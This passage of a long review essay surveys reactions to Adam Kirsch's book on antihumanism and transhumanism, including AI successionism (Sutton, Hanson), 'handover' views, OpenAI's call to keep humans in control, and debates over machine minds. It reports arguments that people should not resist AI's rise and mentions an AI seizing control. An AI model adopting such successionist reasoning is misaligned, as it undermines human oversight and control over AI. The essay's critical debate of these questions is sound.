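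The argument depends mostly on Hanson's definition of a descendant. It makes a student as much a descendant of a teacher as of a parent, which may be a useful way to think about culture, but people don't usually feel that a successful student makes up for the death of a child. Natural selection also doesn't determine what people should want, so couples who use contraception aren't making a mistake just because their genes will be rarer.

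Hanson also assumed there was plenty of time. He wrote in 2023 that AIs were at least decades from replacing people at most tasks, and even further from being able to kill everyone. If he was wrong, people have less time to find out what their AI descendants are like before losing control of them.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from experience, has become the most distinguished advocate of succession. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was inevitable, for four reasons:

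- No government or organization can make humanity act on a single view of how the world should be run.
- Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
- The most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power over time.

Sutton includes "augmented humans" among the possible successors, so he is not predicting that machines must win. He gives reasons to welcome the change. In his history of the universe, dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life, which copies itself without understanding how it works. People are now starting to design intelligence that they understand and can deliberately change. He thinks it is up to us whether to regard the results as our offspring.

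Patel accepted the four premises but did not find them reassuring. He pointed out that Nazis were human, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them just because they were family. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over the world anyway, and that he is open to change because he thinks the world's present state is "pretty bad". He agreed that change should be voluntary, which is a large concession because an inevitable succession would also happen to people who refused it.

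Sutton has continued to make the case. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he holds that it would be wrong to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and that people should not resist their rise. In *The future of AI*, a talk recorded in February, Sutton (2026) presented AI as the universe's next big step. If it is, he thinks people should meet it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

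### How common the view is

In October 2025, the author David A. Price wrote in the Wall Street Journal about people he called "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarizes what they told him. Sutton said it would be all right for humans to go if they were holding the universe back. Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur, said the aim of AI should be a "worthy successor". The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, a critic of these ideas, told Price that believers were few but held positions of great influence.

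Nobody has a good count of how many people hold these views. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes conversations she had soon after moving to San Francisco. She had overheard people say it would be acceptable for everyone to disappear if something better took our place, but she thought this position was uncommon and that most people there wanted humanity to survive. She was more alarmed by the popularity of "handover", in which people live on comfortably under the direction of a benevolent AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, attributes to Teslo an estimate, which is an informed guess rather than a survey result, that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover.

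Kirsch's phrase about the end of "humanity's reign on Earth" is loose enough to cover a handover as well as extinction. If Teslo is right, Kirsch's description fits a substantial number of people working on AI, though few of them want the world without people that the book's subtitle suggests.

*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) gives a much darker account of the industry. It quotes a *New York Times* interview in which the investor Peter Thiel, asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, hesitated for some time before saying yes. Thiel then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. This is a radical form of enhancement, quite different from wanting a machine to replace everyone.

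Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, separates people who want autonomous machines to displace us from people who want to become posthuman themselves, and puts OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in the second group. But Torres thinks the outcome would be the same, because posthumans would find ordinary humans useless, want the resources they consumed, and so not keep them around for long. That may be a good reason to fear posthumans, but it does not show that Altman wants humanity to die out, because people often fail to foresee or accept the consequences of what they want. The prediction also assumes that superior beings would have no affection for inferior ones, which believers in wiser and kinder successors deny.

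Musk may have moved closer to Page's side since their argument in 2015. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further role. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who took Musk to mean that he was ready to replace humans with machines. The metaphor suggests this, though Musk did not say what should happen to humans afterwards.

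Wright argues that transhumanism helps explain why people keep building a technology they think could kill everyone. They usually say that a rival, most likely China, would otherwise build it first. Someone could believe that and still dread AI successors, so continued work on AI is weak evidence of a wish to be replaced.

There is also direct evidence against it. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, a position that rules out handover as well as extinction. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports their proposal that the leading laboratories agree on how far AI may surpass people, and prove that their safeguards work before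 crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman also warned that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it was too far beyond our understanding.

Companies have obvious reasons to reassure the public, and OpenAI also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The proposed limits could rise as safety techniques improved and human capabilities grew, which would allow for the enhanced humans that transhumanists have always wanted. Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, has also rejected handover, although Williams does not believe him and cites more explicit statements by other leaders at the company. Still, these are public commitments to human control by people in a position to build the successor, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry as a whole wants its own replacement.

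### Minds, bodies and computing power

The successor argument depends on machines having minds of the kind that matter. Cooper thinks Kirsch accepts too quickly that a mind is an information-processing system. Cooper argues that human thoughts, moods and feelings come from practical engagement with the world, and that we cannot imagine them without it. In Commonweal, Gertz makes the related objection that minds do not reduce to brains or brains to computers, and that nobody has explained how something purely physical can be conscious. Even Descartes, whom people often blame for separating mind from body, denied that the mind is in the body as a sailor is in a ship.

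If thinking means reaching correct conclusions about difficult questions, AI has answered this objection. In November 2026 it proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof threw the mathematical world into disarray. Cooper could reply that the system depended on people's bodily engagement with the world because it learned from their writings. But that would explain where its abilities came from without showing that it lacked them. Engineers could also give an AI a robot body, which would meet at least part of Cooper's requirement.

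A correct proof is not evidence that the AI that wrote it enjoyed finding it. If Cooper or Gertz is right that experience requires a living body, or something else computers lack, AI successors might prove theorems across the galaxy without feeling any joy or love. The successor argument therefore depends on whether AIs can be conscious, and making them more capable would not settle that question.

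O'Connell makes a different objection to the successor argument in The New York Review of Books. He thinks only someone with an impoverished idea of human life could believe that AI will make humanity obsolete. Tools become obsolete when something else does their job better, but people don't exist to do a job, so treating them as outdated technology is "a bizarre category error". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks 2,739 years of thought in a day gives a machine a better claim to exist. It has less force against someone who believes that AIs will be kinder or happier than people, since O'Connell presumably values kindness and happiness.

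O'Connell also suspects that worries about obsolescence are really about capitalism. He argues that people, not technology itself, discard workers and artists when they use technology to serve the interests of capital.

### Pasquale's advice to deflate AI

In Commonweal in 2023, Pasquale made the more practical suggestion that critics should lower AI's reputation instead of trying to restore humanity's. He pointed out that researchers had found a way to beat the best Go program, that self-driving cars kept crashing in San Francisco, and that chatbots invented facts, including false allegations of abuse against a professor. He thought that enough disappointments like these would make the idea of a machine successor look ridiculous.

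Some of this is out of date. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in San Francisco and several other cities. The Go result showed that a program could be far better than any human and still have strange blind spots, and that may well be true of today's systems. Chatbots still invent facts, and Pasquale was right that experts would need to check their work where errors are serious, but this is no longer a reason to think that the machines can't do important work. Anyone who bases the case for humanity on what AI cannot do will have to keep revising it.

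His points about corporate power have held up better because they do not depend on AI being weak. He observed that businesses and workers often have little choice about adopting AI, and that their use of it gives technology firms more data and more influence over decisions in every industry. Better systems increase this pressure. He also raised questions about copyright, privacy and liability for defamation, which courts and regulators would have to answer however capable the models became.

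Pasquale was especially suspicious of claims that nobody could stop AI. He quoted an old blog post in which Altman wrote that the merging of humans and machines had already begun and "probably cannot be stopped", and he noted that this belief served Altman's commercial interests. Altman now argues that laboratories can and should limit how far AI surpasses people. If laboratories can do this, succession was never inevitable in Sutton's sense, and the companies building AI are responsible for what they choose to build. Altman and Brockman want the laboratories to agree on the limits, whereas Pasquale wanted governments to impose rules on the companies, including OpenAI.

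## What reviewers disputed: one revolt or two, and whether humanism has an answer

Reviewers with very different politics found the book clear and fair. Oliver Wiseman called Kirsch an "even-handed skeptic" in the conservative Washington Free Beacon. Mark O'Connell, who sees transhumanism as an outgrowth of capitalist individualism, called the book "brisk and bracing" in The New York Review of Books. Kirkus Reviews, however, called it alarmist and one-sided, arguing that most writers on the Anthropocene want a better humanity and aren't in revolt against it. The more common complaint was that Kirsch should have argued back, and Gilbert Meilaender wrote in Commonweal that the book ends "not with a bang but a whimper".

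### One revolt or two

Kirsch treats the two schools as one revolt because both think humans are dispensable. Others had linked them before. In The New Atlantis, Charles Rubin recalls that his book *The Green Crusade* (1994) described the transhumanists' world of robots and the deep ecologists' world of Sasquatch as "two sides of the same coin". He adds that "bioconservatives", who oppose radical changes to human biology, have discussed the resemblance for decades. So Kirsch probably didn't create the resemblance by choosing convenient examples. But the bioconservatives disliked both movements, and opponents of two groups often notice their similarities more readily than their differences.

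Meilaender thinks antihumanists and transhumanists are both reluctant to have children. Antihumanists want people to stop having them, and transhumanists hope for a virtual existence that would make them unnecessary. This fits Benatar, MacCormack and the advocates of uploading, but not genetic enhancement, which parents would presumably choose for their children, or Dark Mountain, whose founders want to help people live through the fall of industrial civilization.

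Nolen Gertz argues in Commonweal that the schools are connected by their effects. If people despair of stopping climate change, spending on digital immortality starts to look reasonable. But virtual beings would need huge data centres and a lot of electricity, which would worsen the climate and deepen the despair. Technology companies would then look like rescuers from damage they had helped to cause. This could well happen, but it would not make the schools a single revolt, because movements that want opposite things can still strengthen each other.

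Cooper thinks Kirsch exaggerates how much antihumanists and transhumanists have in common. Antihumanists think people are morally awful, while transhumanists need only think them immature, as Kant thought people were before the Enlightenment, when superstition and convention still ruled them. Cooper adds that if humans are as greedy and short-sighted as antihumanists say, it is hard to see how they could build successors worth looking forward to. Anyone who accepts the antihumanist view of people therefore has good reason to fear the transhumanist project.

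Rubin also sees a difference in what the schools offer, despite the link he drew in 1994. Transhumanists promise power and pleasure. Kurzweil, for example, recommends virtual bodies partly because they would allow new sexual pleasures. O'Connell argues that transhumanists want to push beyond the human, not against it, and that nothing is more human than wanting to transcend the human condition. Transhumanists like to quote the Renaissance philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, who imagined God telling man to give himself whatever shape he preferred. Those who hold this view do not think they are revolting against humanity. Kirsch himself explains, in a passage that Randall quotes, that for them, leaving *Homo sapiens* behind would preserve what is most authentically human about us.

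### Would new minds spare the old ones?

The most sustained attack on Kirsch's pairing comes from Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade who is sympathetic to transhumanism. Ćirković (2026) argues in *The penalty of Adams* that Kirsch is wrong about evolution in assuming that new forms of life must eliminate older ones. Organisms that breathe oxygen did not wipe out those that live without it. Bacteria found new places to live after more complex cells appeared, and birds and lizards are still here after mammals have spread for 66 million years. Ćirković concludes that a world with posthumans could still contain plenty of humans.

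These examples show that new kinds of life need not destroy old ones, but they involve enormous groups of organisms, and humans are a single species. Species that met a more capable relative would be a more informative comparison. Several other kinds of human were alive 100,000 years ago, and all are gone. The Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, not long after modern humans spread through Europe. Researchers disagree about why, and many living people carry some Neanderthal genes.

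Survival can also mean survival at the margins. Many of the organisms that oxygen poisons now live in mud or animal guts, where little oxygen reaches them. Humans might likewise persist wherever the machines had no use for the space, but that would still end what Kirsch calls humanity's reign. Ćirković also argues that a predator can be above birds in the food chain without driving them to extinction. The household cat, which he uses to show this, is a poor example because cats have helped to exterminate several island birds, including Lyall's wren, which vanished from Stephens Island in New Zealand in the 1890s, soon after cats arrived.

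Ćirković calls it "unsupported nonsense" to conclude that AI will exterminate us merely because it is the next step in evolution. That inference is bad, but his examples do not show that extermination is unlikely. He also quotes Hanson's argument that people should not favour their own generation over their descendants, including AIs. This is odd reassurance, since the advice matters only if the two groups' interests conflict.

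Ćirković makes two further arguments against the symmetry:

- Most living transhumanists do not think human extinction is necessary, unavoidable or desirable. He offers no survey to support this, but it agrees with what Bostrom and Ord have written.
- Extinction prevents every later choice, whereas people who take the transhumanist path can still decide where it leads.

The second argument is strong against antihumanists who want everyone gone, because nobody would be left to reconsider. But an AI that seized control could also end human choices while continuing to make its own. Whether that would be any better depends on whether an AI's choices can substitute for ours.

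Ćirković pictures the three positions as a triangle, with humanism and transhumanism close together and antihumanism far from both. In his view, humanity disappears only if it vanishes without trace, so posthumans who kept human values and knowledge would continue it. The triangle is about right for someone who mainly cares about values and knowledge, but someone who cares about *Homo sapiens* itself would place humanism far from both of the other positions, which makes Kirsch's two schools look like one.

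Kirkus Reviews says both the environmentalists and the transhumanists believe that only the collapse of civilization can restore nature's sovereignty, and Ćirković repeats this. This misreading makes the symmetry between the two schools look cruder than it is in the book. Rubin correctly places the claim in Kirsch's account of the environmentalists. Transhumanists, by contrast, need an advanced civilization to build what they want.

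### The forecast alliance

Ćirković calls the partnership Kirsch predicts "an alliance that cannot be". This is too strong, because groups with opposite aims often support the same policy. Kirsch told City Journal that conflicts over birth rates and energy would emerge over the next ten years, so his forecast still has time to come true.

So far, however, the signs are mostly against it. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups asked the US Congress for a moratorium on new data centres, which the leading AI companies need. Elon Musk has said that population collapse is a bigger risk to civilization than global warming. O'Connell notes that Musk founded the brain-implant company Neuralink to achieve "symbiosis with artificial intelligence". This puts him close to the transhumanists on technology, but his worry about population collapse is at odds with the future of 70 million people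 that Kirsch imagined both schools accepting.

The groups that wrote to Congress are mostly ordinary environmentalists, whom Kirsch distinguishes from antihumanists. Paul Kingsnorth is a better test, because Kirsch described him to City Journal as a good example of an antihumanist. Kingsnorth's 2025 book *Against the Machine: On the Unmaking of Humanity* attacks the technological society that transhumanists want to extend. At least one of Kirsch's leading antihumanists is therefore defending humanity against the transhumanists.

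### Repugnance and the limits of progress

In his final chapter, "The Sphere of Spiritual Warfare", Kirsch asks whether humanists can resist the revolt. He first considers the bioethicist Leon Kass, who argued against human cloning in a 1997 essay, "The Wisdom of Repugnance". Kass held that repugnance can express a "deep wisdom, beyond reason's power" to put fully into words. Kirsch objects that many people once felt the same repugnance toward homosexuality and interracial marriage. He thinks that if people rely on such feelings, "reason falls silent when it most needs to be heard".

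Rubin replies that Kass never thought all repugnance was wise. People feel disgust at incest, for example, and on reflection they find good reasons for that disgust. Kass thought cloning deserved the same scrutiny and wrote at length about its ethical problems. On this reading, repugnance is only the start of an argument. That is a fair defence of Kass, but it doesn't help humanism much, because if reasoning has to decide which feelings are wise, humanists still need a reason for objecting to posthumans.

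Meilaender defends repugnance more boldly by denying that reason is enough on its own. He cites Aristotle's view that only people who have been brought up well can usefully study ethics, and C. S. Lewis's remark that the head rules the belly "through the chest", meaning through trained emotions. Someone who felt no attachment to human life might never see why its loss would matter, however well they reasoned. But people who opposed interracial marriage had trained emotions too, which their parents and neighbours considered sound. Meilaender needs a way to tell good training from bad, and he finds it in Christianity.

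Kirsch also thinks humanists would betray their own principles if they opposed the posthuman future. Setting "an arbitrary limit to progress" would make them reactionaries and conflict with the freedom, reason and moral autonomy they claim to honour. Rubin answers that this assumes the other side stands for those ideals. Scientific materialism, which both schools draw on, casts doubt on whether people are free. And if environmentalists tried to end humanity as quickly as their own predictions imply is necessary, they would probably leave little room for personal freedom.

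Meilaender points out that a limit need not be arbitrary. Most liberal societies forbid people to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that justifies contracts. A humanist could object to an AI takeover on the same grounds. The argument is weaker against an adult who wants a better memory or a much longer life, since the humanist would be restricting that person's freedom without protecting anyone's. Kirsch's dilemma holds for voluntary enhancement, but he extends it to the whole posthuman future.

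Ćirković attacks humanism from the opposite direction. He asks whether a society committed to "mere humanism" would have to ban advanced AI, and how it would cope with a fanatic who had weapons of mass destruction. He thinks evolution will continue whatever people want, so they should try to steer it. These are fair questions for a humanist government, but biological evolution is slow, and people can decline to build a successor without stopping the species from changing. Kirsch is also a strange target, because he rejects the kind of limit Ćirković accuses him of wanting.

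### Did Kirsch surrender?

Kirsch finds one resource in religion. He discusses Patrick Deneen and Adrian Vermeule, Catholic critics of liberalism, and concludes that believers can give up power and freedom without feeling a loss, because they serve something greater than themselves. Rubin expected him to use this idea against the revolt, perhaps to restrain the transhumanists' ambitions, but Kirsch finds the same spirit of sacrifice in the two schools and admires it. He says humanists have no obligation to greet the posthuman future "with joy", and in his last sentence he hopes that we have not been born into the final generation, "the one that sees humanity as we have known it disappear".

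Rubin calls this ending irresponsible, with the philosopher Hans Jonas in mind, who held that people have a duty to ensure that humanity continues. Kirsch writes that our projects would become absurd if we knew the species would disappear in fifty years, and Rubin asks how much more absurd they would be if we had made its disappearance our goal. People can work for ends they will not live to see because their descendants will benefit, but they would have much less reason to maintain bridges or governments if they planned to have no descendants. Rubin would rather people hope to spare each new generation from extinction than hope they were born early enough to miss it.

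Rubin goes too far when he writes that Kirsch has "effectively joined in advocating" extinction. Kirsch told City Journal that he was arguing neither for the revolt nor against it, and Publishers Weekly also found that he did not take a side. The book's last sentence supports him, because someone who wanted humanity to end would not call it bad luck to be there when it did. But although Kirsch remains loyal to humanity, he concedes the argument to its opponents. He dismisses the humanist objection, the main reply available to people like himself, as reactionary, and the view of history he gave Templeton Ideas makes resistance look futile.

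Kidd sees less to regret in this. Near the end of the book, Kirsch writes that the revolt "casts doubt on the goodness of the human species and its whole history", and Kidd finds it hard to disagree. In his own copy of the review, Kidd says that Kirsch concludes "misanthropically". He thinks optimists must face a depressing record of moral failure, and that most people are too attached to the species as it is to accept drastic limits on themselves. That record is a good reason to doubt human goodness, but it does not show that humans should disappear, since a species can behave badly and still be capable of doing better.

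### Religious and conservative answers

John F. Haught, a Catholic theologian, makes this last point in Commonweal, writing that "we need to get rid of our sins, not ourselves". He thinks antihumanists focus too narrowly on the Earth. Over 13.8 billion years, the universe has produced life, then awareness, and then beings who can seek truth and care about right and wrong. In his view, anyone who welcomes their extinction welcomes the end of the most remarkable thing the universe is known to have produced. Haught also asks why anyone should trust the antihumanists' thoughts if thought is worthless.

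The question about trust does not refute Benatar, who can trust his reasoning and still believe it would be better if nobody existed to reason. Haught's account of the cosmos gives people a grander reason to value thought, but it does not require the thinkers to be human, and transhumanists would happily accept it. Haught partly recognizes this. Following the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, he looks forward to an "ultra-human" stage of creation, but he says it need not replace humanity or radically alter the human body. Instead, people would come together around a shared hope.

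Meilaender gives a Christian reason to value *Homo sapiens* in particular. Christians believe that God honoured human life by becoming a human being with a human body, so they honour it too, without needing to think of people as the source of all value. This is the most direct answer to Kirsch's question of whether the species' existence has absolute value, but only for people who accept the doctrine. Meilaender acknowledges that even they need not expect the species to last forever on Earth, because the Book of Revelation foretells the end of the present world.

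He also has an argument that doesn't depend on faith. The philosopher Larry Temkin compared a family of three generations, aged 60, 35 and 9, with the same family 10,000 years later. The grandmother, mother and daughter would then be 10,060, 10,035 and 10,009, and the differences in their ages would hardly matter. Much of what people value in being a parent or a child comes from being at different stages of life, and near-immortality would take that away. That would be a real loss, although plenty of people might accept it to keep their parents alive.

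Randall, director of research at the conservative National Association of Scholars, thinks transhumanism will outlast antihumanism because despair is exhausting, and he doubts people can sustain it for more than a generation or two. He thinks they are more likely to give up their bodies because the alternative is fun than because they hate being human, so humanists need to appeal to delight as well as repugnance. This is good advice, but Randall barely follows it. He parodies Andrew Marvell's lines about the grave to point out that nobody embraces on the internet.

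### Kirsch's later argument from experience

Kirsch came closer to an argument of this kind in *Why AI Is Incorrigibly Didactic*, an essay The Atlantic published in June 2026. The blogger David Labaree reposted most of it as *Why AI Can Never Replace Human Ingenuity* and called it the most heartening piece he had read about human creativity and AI.

Kirsch asked ChatGPT for a story about the triumph of evil. It wrote about a city called Vey, where the keeper of a great clock controls time and the citizens hardly notice that they have lost their freedom. He then asked for a more literary version and one in the style of Jane Austen. The sentences grew longer and some noble families appeared, but the moral stayed the same. When he simply asked for a story, it wrote about a frog that solves a mystery by listening to everyone and a lighthouse keeper who refuses a king's reward.

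Kirsch thinks the morals are banal because the system reproduces patterns in existing text, and people say such things to one another all the time. In his view, a great writer can get beyond convention by drawing on experience, which language never fully captures, but a language model can't because it has no access to "an experience or a reality that lies outside of language". He expects AI to free writers to tell us what it is like to be human "from the inside", just as photography freed painters to turn to Impressionism and Cubism once cameras could record how things looked.

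In the book, Kirsch had no good reply to the claim that some other form of life could do whatever humans do. He has since found one: if there were no people, no successor, however intelligent, could report at first hand what it is like to be human.

His evidence is weaker. He quotes ChatGPT's statement that it has no experience of style, but by his own account ChatGPT repeats patterns in what people have written, so we can learn nothing about its inner life from that statement. A few stories from one chatbot also can't establish that AI will never change how people think. Even if his argument is sound, it applies only to systems that learn from language, so it would not rule out a machine that learned about the world through cameras and limbs, or an uploaded mind that remembered having a body.

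Being irreplaceable is also not enough to justify humanity's survival. Benatar would say that nobody would be left to miss the reports. MacCormack could use the same argument against humanity, since people drive other species to extinction, and each species' own way of experiencing the world is lost with it.
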